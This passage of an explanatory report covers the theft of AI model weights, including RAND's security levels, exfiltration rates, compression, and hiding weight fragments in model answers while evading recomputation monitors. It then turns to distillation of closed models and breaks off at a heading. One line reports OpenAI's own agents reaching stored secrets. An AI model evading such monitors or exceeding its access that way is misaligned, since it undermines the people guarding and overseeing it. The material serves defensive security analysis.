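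Hardware limits the public more than it limits a state. In 2023, shawwn noted that the largest LLaMA ran on a single A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip that cost about $2 an hour to rent. He must have meant a compressed version, because the model's 65 billion parameters take up 130 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, and an A100 holds at most 80. At one byte each, they take up 65 gigabytes and fit. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each, or at least 13 such chips, before counting the memory it uses while running. That is too much for most hobbyists, but any organisation capable of stealing the weights could rent or buy the chips. Serving the stolen model to millions of users would take many more, but a thief would not need to do that to find software flaws or speed up its own research.

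People who obtain weights must also learn how to use them well. Many early users of LLaMA thought it was poor, and shawwn blamed the settings in Meta's sample code. The code chose words too randomly and didn't discourage repetition, so the model's output rambled. He changed the settings, published his version and concluded that LLaMA was close to GPT-3. Thousands of people can work on such problems and share solutions after a public leak, while a secret thief has to solve them alone. A large laboratory or an intelligence agency would probably manage.

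After a public leak, the developer knows that withdrawing the model will not remove it from circulation. Governments and software companies can prepare for its misuse, and other developers can study the leaked copy, as Company C did in O'Brien and colleagues' scenario. After an undetected theft, nobody knows to prepare. If the developer later found a dangerous ability in the model and shut it down, its customers would lose access but the thief would not, and the developer could reasonably believe that the recall had worked.

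## How can weights be stolen, and how well are they guarded?

If a thief can take weights without the public finding out, the known cases are weak evidence of how safe the remaining weights are. Another way to judge their safety is to compare the defences with the attackers they would have to stop.

Much of the discussion of these defences uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 specialists, including security staff at leading AI companies and national security officials, and listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights. They generally included a method only if somebody had used it in a real attack on some computer system, or if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely to work.

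The 38 methods fall into nine categories. Several are ordinary computer crime, such as exploiting flaws in software, stealing passwords, or finding a less protected copy of the weights. Others go through a supplier's equipment or the specialised software that runs AI models. Attackers can also intercept signals, enter a building, or bribe, blackmail or plant an employee. The list also includes armed break-ins, military takeover and distillation.

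RAND stresses that strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another. A thief who bribes an engineer or finds a forgotten backup can take the weights even if the company's other defenses are excellent.

### Five attackers and five levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defines a security level for each. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

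| Level | Attackers it should be able to stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Multi-factor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard, two independent layers of defence |
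| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The same government could mount either an SL4 or an SL5 attack, depending on how much it wants the particular model. The leading groups can each mount more than 100 standard operations a year, but even the most capable states give top priority to only a handful. Eight of the 38 methods are probably feasible for states but not for the three weaker classes of attacker, so a company that plans only for criminals may never consider them.

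In 2024, RAND wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but disagreed much more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If a company claimed to have reached SL4, outsiders would therefore learn which measures it has taken, but experts would still disagree about which attackers those measures could stop.

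### How size slows a thief

Weights are large, which helps the defender. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, occupies 2.8 terabytes. A connection of 1 gigabit per second carries 125 megabytes per second, so an intruder who could use all of it would copy the model in about six hours. At 1 megabyte per second, copying would take about 32 days, which gives the company a month to notice.

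A company can create that delay with egress limits, which cap how much data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Anthropic introduced them in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It called the limits "preliminary" and expected to lower them over time, until even an intruder who had otherwise broken deep into its systems would find it very hard to get the weights out unnoticed. The company also reported that setting the limits had the side benefit of forcing it to work out what data was leaving its systems.

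A limit on outgoing data has to cover all the servers together, not just each one separately. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a thief who breaks into 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If every server could send 1 megabyte per second, all 2.8 terabytes would be out in under five minutes.

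An output limit also has to leave room for customers' answers. RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits are worthwhile, with some considering them an extremely useful defence that would barely affect legitimate use, and others considering them ineffective and very harmful to the service. How tight the limit can be depends largely on what the service sends. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, by Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), puts a typical user's text at ten pages a day, or about 30 kilobytes. Half an hour of video comes to more than a gigabyte. The paper suggests separating the servers that run the language model from those that send out finished sound and images, so that the language model servers can have a much tighter limit.

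### What compression does to the estimate

A thief can also compress the weights before sending them. Developers already compress models by rounding the weights, but they need the compressed model to run well. Brown and colleagues point out that a thief can compress the weights much further, accept a damaged copy and repair it later with more training.

They tried this on Qwen2-1.5B, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters. They reduced it from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15 and then trained it briefly. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. If the method worked as well on the 2.8-trillion-parameter model, which starts at 8 bits per parameter, it would shrink the files about sevenfold, to 400 gigabytes. At 1 megabyte per second, the theft would take less than five days instead of 32.

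Compression may not work equally well on every model. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 fell from 70.5% to 48.5% when compressed to about 1.5 bits per parameter, although it received much less repair training. However, the researchers found signs that larger models compress better, and suggest that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model might shrink 160-fold. For that model, they measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not whether it could still answer questions. Nobody has published such a test on a leading closed model, so five days is a plausible but untested estimate.

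Brown and colleagues also calculate how likely a thief is to finish before being caught. They imagine an intruder who controls a server, hides pieces of the weights in the model's answers and collects them through fake customer accounts. The number of days needed is

T = M / (c × E × N × s)

where M is the size of the weights, c is how many times smaller compression makes them, E is the output each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of the output that can hold hidden data. If the company has a fixed chance p of noticing on any given day, the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed is (1 − p)^T.

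The paper applies this to a model roughly like GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each. It assumes at most 200,000 accounts, a tenth of the output available for hiding data, and a 0.1% daily chance of detection. With text alone and no compression, the theft would take 6,000 days, or more than 16 years, and the thief would have about one chance in 400 of finishing undetected. With 32-fold compression, it would take 188 days, and the chance would rise to 83%.

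These results depend heavily on the assumed chance of detection, which the researchers call highly situational. If the company had a 1% chance of noticing each day, the thief's chance of success with compression would fall from 83% to 15%. The researchers also chose 32-fold compression as an extreme case that strains their method.

The formula may overstate the risk of stealing the weights slowly. It keeps the daily chance of detection constant, so every additional day adds risk. But a thief who sends half as much data per day is probably harder to notice. If halving the traffic also halves the daily chance of detection, the theft takes twice as long and the overall risk stays about the same. The thief would then lose only time, though that can still be a serious loss because the model becomes more outdated during the transfer.

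### Checking answers for hidden data

A company can make it much harder to hide data in a model's answers by recomputing some of those answers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, then picks one using random numbers, which the computer generates from a starting value called a seed. Rinberg and colleagues propose recording the seed for every answer and having a separate, trusted server recompute a random sample of the answers. With the same model, question and seed, the trusted server should produce the same tokens. If an intruder changed some tokens to carry hidden data, the recomputed answer will differ from the original.

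The match is never perfect, because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. In the experiments, this left the choice uncertain for about 2% of tokens. An intruder who wants to stay unnoticed has to hide data within that variation. The researchers calculate that, on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, this leaves less than 0.5% of the original capacity for hidden data, which slows the thief more than 200-fold. The check takes less computation than producing the answers did, because a model can process a finished text all at once instead of token by token.

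For a 1-terabyte model behind a service that sends out about a terabyte a day, the researchers estimate that the check would lengthen a theft from about one day to more than 200. By the same arithmetic, a 2.8-terabyte model would take about 560 days to steal, or about 80 if the thief first compressed it to 400 gigabytes. A company that ignores compression will therefore overestimate how much time it has. A thief who needs 80 days could still get the model before open-weight ones catch up, since Bengio and colleagues say only that the lag is less than a year.

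The calculation assumes that the server and logs can be trusted, that the intruder cannot predict which answers the company will check, and that the intruder has no other way to get the weights out, such as physical access to the machines. The tests covered models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones.

A company must also decide how much suspicious behaviour should set off an alarm. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested an alarm that went off at the first token the earlier method would class as dangerous. It went off on nearly every harmless series of answers and completely missed the simpler of two simulated attacks. This is only partly a failure of the earlier method, because Rinberg and colleagues had left each company to choose its own alarm rule.

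The newer paper's own detection rule adds up weak evidence over many answers. It typically caught the simpler attack within 6 to 14 answers and raised no false alarms in the tests. An attacker who knew the seeds could sometimes leak data slowly enough to escape notice for all 250 answers in the test. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues think that stealing a whole model at that speed could be impractical, but that small secrets would still be at risk. Keri Warr, who co-wrote both papers, works at Anthropic, so at least one leading laboratory is involved in this research. The published results come from open-weight models, not from a commercial service.

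### Employees, chips and watermarks

Limits on network traffic don't stop someone from copying the weights onto a drive and leaving the building, so companies also restrict who can access the weights. Under Anthropic's two-party control, an employee who wants access must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. A thief who has stolen one employee's account would still need to deceive or recruit another person.

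RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should be able to get such permission. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to a few dozen at most, while others thought a cut that deep was unnecessary or unworkable. Better software can make a cut easier. Most researchers need to run or adapt a model, not copy its files, so a company can give them a tool that lets them do that work without being able to copy the weights.

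In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents reached stored secrets in its systems, so a model can itself be an insider risk.

Encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but a server normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and an intruder who controls the server can copy them then. Confidential computing closes much of this gap by decrypting the weights only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read. The chip must first prove that it is running approved software. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, although in mid-2024 the technology was not ready for everyday use with large models. It also depends on the chip and the approved software being secure, and an attacker may still get data out through a flaw in that software.

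Brown and colleagues tested three defenses that alter the weights themselves. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3% to 10% harder to compress. Rearranging the weights at intervals, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together, looked promising until the researchers found a way to realign the pieces. The most useful defense was a hidden watermark that recorded where and when a copy had been in use. It took a tenth of a second to add and survived ordinary fine-tuning, but the researchers did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove it. A watermark can help a company trace a stolen copy, as Mistral's may have done with Miqu.

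### What companies promise, and who checks

In its May 2025 report on ASL-3, Anthropic said it had added more than 100 security controls and that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related matters. It also required partners that run its models to have equivalent controls. The ASL-3 security standard covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and untargeted attacks by states. It excludes states that target Anthropic specifically and any insider who has or can request access to systems that process weights.

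Despite the similar name, ASL-3 is therefore a somewhat weaker standard than RAND's SL3, which is meant to withstand insiders generally. Two-party control still makes theft harder for the employees whom ASL-3 excludes, but Anthropic did not claim to be secure against them. It justified excluding the strongest attackers by saying that further tests should confirm that the model would not make them much more dangerous. Even if they do, such attackers might still try to steal it, since a state might want the weights to help its own AI companies.

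Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to RAND's levels. Its 2025 versions recommended SL2 for models that could substantially help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. These recommendations are weaker than commitments, and Google DeepMind has said that what it does may depend on whether other companies adopt similar measures. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required stronger security for models it rated "High" in a dangerous capability. It listed measures such as restricted access, monitoring and independent audits, but did not tie them to RAND's scale. It is difficult to say which of the three companies promised more, because Anthropic named the attackers it had in mind, while Google DeepMind named a security level and OpenAI named controls.

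All three have signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. They can leave out the strongest states if they can justify it. The Code exempts a model from the security commitment if a more capable model is openly downloadable, on the reasonable assumption that guarding the weaker model would achieve little. The Commission's AI Office supervises compliance.

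Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum next to the value of a leading model. The law lets each company choose its level of security, so a developer that promises little can comply easily.

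Companies' promises about security are only weakly verified. Companies hire outside auditors and security testers, and Anthropic says that such reviews led to important improvements in its ASL-3 design. It also holds certificates such as ISO 27001, for which an auditor checks that a company manages security systematically. Such an audit is useful, but it does not show that a particular attacker would fail. Neither the Code nor SB 53 requires an independent body to certify that a company has reached a given RAND level. Customers and governments mostly have to rely on the company's own account, and publishing much more detail would help attackers.

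### Can a laboratory hold out against a determined state?

There are reasons for pessimism beyond RAND's verdict on SL5. Anthropic excluded targeted state attacks from the threats ASL-3 covers, and none of the commitments above includes SL5. Intelligence agencies have lost some of their own most closely guarded hacking tools. States can also reuse an expensive attack method against many targets, so its cost may not deter them. In 2026, two start-ups with far fewer resources than a state got into internal systems at OpenAI and Anthropic within three days, although neither is known to have reached any weights. RAND adds that companies are in an even harder position if their own country's intelligence services are willing to act against them.

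Defenders can reply that they don't need to make theft impossible. Rinberg and colleagues argue that good monitoring forces a thief either to copy the model quickly and get caught or to copy it so slowly that it loses its value before the copy is complete. An interrupted theft may also achieve little, because part of a model is worth far less than all of it. A company that could detect the copying within a day and stop it within hours of detection would be fairly safe from a thief who needed five days.

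This reply is strong against a remote intruder who must send the weights out through a monitored connection. It is much weaker against an insider with a drive, a compromised chip supplier, or an intruder who has taken control of the monitoring. RAND therefore wants SL4 systems to enforce output limits in hardware, which an intruder cannot switch off with a stolen password. A state may also not care about being caught once it has the whole model.

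A state could also try to obtain the methods used to build the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), identifies 44 ways such knowledge can get out, including casual conversations and conference talks. Weights are easier to guard because a company can keep them in a few places and watch for large transfers, while an important idea may fit into one sentence. The ideas are also valuable, since better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

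## How does training on a model's outputs copy its abilities?

In distillation, a student model is trained on a teacher model's answers, which an imitator can collect as an ordinary customer, without a break-in. How much of the teacher's ability the student gains depends on what the answers reveal and what the student could already do.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, who worked at Google, named distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted to move what a large, slow model had learned into a small one that took less computing power to run.

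Developers usually train an image classifier on pictures that each have one correct label. The trained classifier assigns a probability to every label, including the wrong ones. For example, it gives a picture of a BMW a very low probability of being a garbage truck and a much lower one of being a carrot. A student model trained to reproduce all these probabilities also learns which things resemble each other. It would not learn this from the correct labels alone.

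A language model produces such a list of probabilities for every token. Suppose a sentence begins "The patient has a" and only three words can follow: "fever", "cough" and "rash". The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the student's probabilities (q) are from the teacher's (p):

D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

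D = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.085

The divergence is measured in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms, and it is zero when the two lists match. Training changes the student's weights to reduce the divergence, which here means making "fever" more likely and the other two words less likely. Hinton and his colleagues minimise a closely related quantity, the cross-entropy −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ, which is about 0.887 in this example. The cross-entropy equals the divergence plus 0.802, a number that depends only on the teacher, so reducing one reduces the other.

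When the teacher is confident, its small probabilities are too close to zero to affect the training much. The paper solves this by dividing the scores behind the probabilities by a number called the temperature, to make the probabilities more even. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. The student trains at the same temperature and uses a temperature of 1 after training.

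The researchers tested this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the usual way made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74.

In another test, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test, mainly because it had learned that 3s hardly ever occur. Once the researchers corrected for that, it read 98.6% of the threes correctly. They chose the size of the correction using the test images, which makes the result look slightly better. Even so, the student had learned to recognise 3s without seeing any in training, from the probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to images of other digits.

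### What a customer sees

Customers of an API usually see only the word the server draws at each step, not the probabilities behind it. The imitator trains the student to make that word more likely by reducing −ln q for it. If the word is "fever", the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, and the student is trained as if "fever" were the only right answer. One time in ten the word is "rash", and the training step makes "rash" more likely instead.

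Over many draws, these pushes average out to the one that the full probabilities would have given. Training on text therefore teaches the same thing as training on the probabilities, but much less efficiently. An imitator would need around 100 draws at the same point in the sentence to estimate the teacher's 0.1 for "rash" to within about 0.03, and in long replies the same run of words rarely comes up twice. At each step, GPT-4 computes a probability for each of the roughly 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary, but a customer receives only a single token, which carries at most 17 bits of information.

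*Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) calls these two methods logit-level and sequence-level distillation. Anyone can use logit-level distillation on an open-weight teacher, because the weights produce all the probabilities. Imitators of a closed model mostly have to use sequence-level distillation and make up for the lost information by training on many replies.

### Why the replies do not give away the weights

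Some APIs used to return more than text, which let researchers recover some of the models' weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted the entire last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20.

The last layer of a language model turns an internal list of numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The list is much shorter than the vocabulary. In the largest LLaMA, for example, the list has 8,192 numbers and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so the scores can vary in only 8,192 independent directions, whatever the prompts. An outsider can find the length of the list by collecting the scores for enough random prompts and counting these directions. The outsider can also use the same data to recover the weights of the last layer, up to an unknown linear transformation.

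No commercial API returned the full list of scores, but OpenAI's returned the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers raise the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers pushed four tokens at a time into the top five and used the results to reconstruct the full list.

The researchers had OpenAI's permission and deleted the data afterwards. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only the length of the internal list, which OpenAI confirmed. They estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost $2,000 to $8,000, depending on the version. OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

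In the largest LLaMA, that layer would hold only about 0.4% of the parameters (262 million of 65 billion). Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer, and no immediate practical use for the first. Distillation doesn't require recovering the original model's weights, because the student has its own. The student can even have a different size and design.

### Four ways to use a teacher

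The simplest method is to fine-tune the student on questions paired with the teacher's answers. The student picks up the teacher's format, tone and refusal habits, along with the content of the tasks in the questions.

The imitator can also train the student on the teacher's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. This gives the student examples of how to divide up a problem, try an approach, check it and start again. *TraceForge* (2026) lists earlier projects that did this, including Distilling Step-by-Step, which used a larger model's explanations to train small models for particular tasks, and Orca, which used such explanations more broadly. Many providers now hide or summarise their models' reasoning, so an imitator may see little of it.

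A teacher can also grade the student's answers. The student writes several, the teacher picks the best, and training makes answers of that kind more likely. The student can learn the teacher's judgement this way without copying its wording. The Chinese company DeepSeek did something similar with one of its own models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company had its DeepSeek-V3 model compare pairs of answers, four times per pair and in random order. The company kept 66,000 pairs with a clear difference and used them to train a reward model, which then scored the helpfulness of its new model, R1.

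Finally, a teacher can write tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, learned this way without worked solutions to copy. It was rewarded only for correct answers and for following a set format, yet its score on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This suggests that a teacher supplying problems and tests would mainly be choosing what the student practises. The experiment does not show how much better a strong model's problems would be than those from textbooks and competitions.

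### When imitators copied style but not knowledge

In early 2023, researchers fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers. The makers of one such model, Vicuna, claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested that kind of claim by training models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. Users had already posted enough of these conversations online that the researchers did not need OpenAI's API.

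Paid raters who did not know which model had written which answer judged about 70% of the imitation models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. The imitation models did less well on more objective tests. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA's score fell from 20 to 15 after training, while ChatGPT scored 31. Training on more conversations did not improve the results on facts, coding or general knowledge, but using a larger base model did.

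The imitators had mostly learned to sound like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, LLaMA without imitation training also used one 13% of the time, and the best-trained imitator used one 81% of the time. ChatGPT, asked again, used one 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitator's explanation of a machine-learning method had the same structure as ChatGPT's but was completely wrong. Raters without specialist knowledge could easily miss such errors.

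Imitating a single ability worked much better. The researchers gave ChatGPT ten sample questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions and had it write 6,000 more. Training on these raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20 to 27, about two-thirds of the way to ChatGPT's 31. An imitator can therefore get much further by copying one ability than by trying to copy everything.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use that knowledge. If so, a few thousand of the teacher's answers cannot give the student knowledge it lacks. But they tested only copying, and noted that an imitator could also use the teacher's judgements for reinforcement learning or choose its questions more cleverly.

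### When reasoning was easier to copy

Reasoning models made imitation look far more effective. In January 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller open models on about 800,000 examples that it had generated with R1 and filtered for correctness and readability, according to the newsletter The Sequence. The six were Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and DeepSeek used no reinforcement learning on them.

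According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), the students with 32 and 70 billion parameters outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini on coding and mathematics. Distillation also improved a small model more than applying R1's reinforcement learning to it directly. These results come from DeepSeek, which had an interest in promoting its models, but it published the students' weights so that others could test them.

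Distillation spares the student most of the search for a good method. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million attempted solutions during training (10,400 steps with 512 attempts each), and many of them failed. The student trains only on the solutions that worked. A small model may also fail at hard problems too often to learn much from its own attempts.

Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, ran a more controlled experiment, which helps to explain the difference from 2023. They collected questions with known answers in mathematics, science, logic and coding, and gave R1 up to five attempts to answer each one correctly. They then fine-tuned three open models on about 18,000 of R1's solutions. For comparison, they trained the same models on R1's answers without the reasoning. They also trained them on reasoning from GPT-4o, a weaker model that does not normally reason at length,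 after instructing it to imitate the structure of R1's reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and then on the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

| Training data | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Ministral, 8 billion | Qwen2.5, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 / 6.7 | 52.8 / 10.0 | 76.8 / 16.7 |
| R1's answers only | 40.6 / 6.7 | 56.2 / 13.3 | 78.8 / 20.0 |
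| GPT-4o's reasoning, altered to end in wrong answers | 48.2 / 10.0 | 62.8 / 20.0 | 80.2 / 26.7 |
| GPT-4o's reasoning in R1's style | 64.2 / 16.7 | 77.0 / 33.3 | 83.4 / 46.7 |
| R1's reasoning and answers | 68.4 / 23.3 | 78.2 / 33.3 | 89.0 / 53.3 |

Training on the answers alone helped little, as in 2023. Adding R1's reasoning greatly improved every student model, although R1 still scored much higher, at 96.8% and 76.7%.

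The gains also varied by subject. The Qwen student closed about 61% of its gap to R1 on both mathematics tests, but only 31% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. This fits the earlier finding about facts, since a fact about chemistry helps only with the questions that need it, while a habit such as checking each step is useful on thousands of problems.

A student that already has the necessary knowledge may need few examples. In 2025, the s1 project trained a reasoning model on just 1,000. *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reported notable gains in reasoning from fewer than 920. Such a small set can hardly contain much new mathematics, so it must mostly teach the student to make better use of what it knows.

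### What the student learns from the reasoning

Training the 8-billion-parameter student on GPT-4o's imitation of R1's style worked almost as well as training it on R1's own reasoning. Lippmann and Yang attribute this to structure. In 17,000 successful solutions by a reasoning model, they found recurring stages in which the model restated the problem, explored approaches, checked results and drew a conclusion. Words such as "Wait" or "What if" marked the shifts between stages. R1-Zero had developed a similar habit during training without being told to, and its use of "wait" suddenly increased when reconsidering its work.

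The evidence for style alone is weaker than the paper's title implies, and Lippmann and Yang say they do not claim that style is enough. GPT-4o is a capable model, and its reasoning contained correct mathematics as well as the right phrases. Even in the solutions with wrong answers, the reasoning was sound up to the answer. Training on those solutions instead of R1's bare answers raised the Qwen student's score by only 1.4 points on MATH500 and two problems on AIME. The benefit was much clearer for the two smaller students.

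*Shape of Thought* (2025) found the same effect in models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and offers two explanations. One is that reasoning that ends in a wrong answer often contains many valid steps. The other is that model-written solutions are closer than human ones to what the student would write, which makes them easier to learn from. To test the second, the researchers had a language model paraphrase human solutions, and students learned more from the paraphrases than from the originals.

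Researchers disagree about whether students acquire the teacher's reasoning or only its appearance. *Hán Dān Xué Bú (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* compared 14 models and found that teachers tended to put more effort into problems that humans find harder, with a correlation of 0.64. The distilled students copied the length of the reasoning but largely lost this pattern. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* examined the internals of Qwen models and found that distillation had considerably changed how they represent reasoning, including self-correction and the checking of calculations. This is evidence that distillation changes more than the student's vocabulary, but it does not show that the student reasons as the teacher does. For someone who wants to use the student, its test scores matter more than this dispute, provided it does similarly well on new kinds of problems.

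Hiding a model's chain of thought makes some of its abilities harder to copy, but not others. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student on 10,000 answers from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen teacher. The student scored 67.8% on MATH-500 when the answers included the teacher's working, and 31.4% when they didn't. Removing the working did not hurt the student's coding, presumably because a finished program already shows how to solve the problem. The drop in mathematics may overstate the value of the teacher's reasoning, since training on bare answers can also teach a capable student to stop working problems through.

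An imitator also has partial substitutes for hidden reasoning. Many models finish thinking and then write a short explanation that customers can see. *When Internalization Fails* tested several shortened versions of R1's and QwQ-32B's output as training material, and this explanation gave the best balance between accuracy and length. An imitator can also have a different model invent reasoning that leads to the teacher's answer. *TraceForge* reports that in earlier work this reasoning was better training material than answers alone, and sometimes better than the teacher's original reasoning.

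### What limits a student

In Lippmann and Yang's results, a student's score depended heavily on its base model. After training on the same R1 solutions, the Llama student solved 7 of the 30 AIME problems and the Qwen student solved 16. A company with a strong base model therefore gets more from the same stolen or purchased answers than a hobbyist with a small one. The company first needed the data and computing power to build or obtain that base model.

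*The Quality-Utility Paradox* reports that training a small model on polished solutions from a stronger model can leave it worse at mathematics than training it on solutions it wrote itself. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that training on another model's outputs forces a model to reason in a style it uses poorly. For example, Qwen models trained on a Llama model's outputs stopped laying out mathematics in their usual way. *TraceForge* tries to solve this problem by keeping a strong teacher's answer and writing new reasoning for it in the style of the student's own model family. *Where Did This Sentence Come from?* instead selects training examples based on how the teacher and student diverge on them. These methods suggest that an imitator can overcome a mismatch in style, but only with extra work.

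The imitator's questions must also cover the abilities it wants. The digit experiment shows that full probabilities can teach a student about things missing from its examples, but text alone conveys much less of this indirect information. In a 2023 experiment, training on conversations about a wide range of subjects did not improve factual knowledge, while training on 6,000 targeted questions improved it a great deal. If a teacher refuses to answer questions about pathogens, the imitator gets refusals to train on and must find the missing knowledge elsewhere.

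Long tasks are probably the hardest to copy from text. An agent, a model that works through many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor, has to deal with the consequences of its earlier actions. A record of the teacher's work shows what to do in the situations the teacher reached. If the student makes a mistake the teacher would not have made, it may end up in a situation for which it has no example. If a student gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from errors, it will complete only 37% of tasks with 100 steps. At 99.9%, it will complete 90%.

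Skill at short problems also does not automatically carry over to longer tasks. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 share a base model, but R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, up from V3's 39.2%. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, the score rose only from 42.0% to 49.2%. DeepSeek explained that it had little reinforcement-learning data for software engineering. A student model that copied R1's mathematical reasoning would presumably also improve little at software engineering.

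There is little evidence on how well agents' abilities transfer. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) measures whether tool-using agents share phrases, templates and patterns of behaviour that one may have inherited from another. Such similarities can suggest distillation, but they do not show that the student completes tasks as reliably as the teacher. An imitator could also run the student on real tasks and ask the teacher to correct its mistakes, or train it with reinforcement learning. Both approaches help the student handle unfamiliar situations, but they require building realistic environments and running the student in them many times.

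### Can a student surpass its teacher?

Gudibande and colleagues thought that the teacher's abilities set a rough upper limit on an imitator's. But two of Lippmann and Yang's student models, trained on GPT-4o's reasoning, did better than GPT-4o on AIME 2024. GPT-4o solved five of the 30 problems when instructed to reason in R1's style, while the Ministral student solved ten and the Qwen student solved 14. With only 30 problems and one attempt at each, the exact margins are unreliable, but the Qwen student also beat GPT-4o on MATH500, by 83.4% to 81.2%.

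Part of the explanation is that the students learned only from GPT-4o's correct solutions. The researchers had GPT-4o attempt each question up to five times, checked its work against the known answers and discarded the failures. A teacher that solves a problem one time in five will produce at least one correct solution in five attempts about two-thirds of the time. The Qwen model was also about as good as GPT-4o at mathematics before the experiment began, so it had more to gain from a better way of working than from GPT-4o's knowledge.

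This only works if the imitator can recognise good answers. A program can easily check answers in mathematics and much of programming. Legal arguments and designs for biological experiments are much harder to check, so the imitator may have to rely on the teacher model or human specialists to judge them.

Copying can also be the first stage of training. DeepSeek began R1's training with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to improve the model much further. A rival could take such examples from a closed model, then use reinforcement learning with its own problems and automatic checks. Once the rival had the examples, it could keep improving its own model even if the closed model were shut down.

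## What is the evidence that rivals distilled closed models?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the US government all say that competitors have distilled American models without permission, and most of their accusations concern Chinese companies. The evidence comes largely from the accusers' own records. A provider can see which accounts sent requests and what its model answered, and it can sometimes work out who controlled the accounts. It usually has to infer that a company trained a model on the answers, because it cannot see what happened to them afterwards.

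### OpenAI's accusations against DeepSeek

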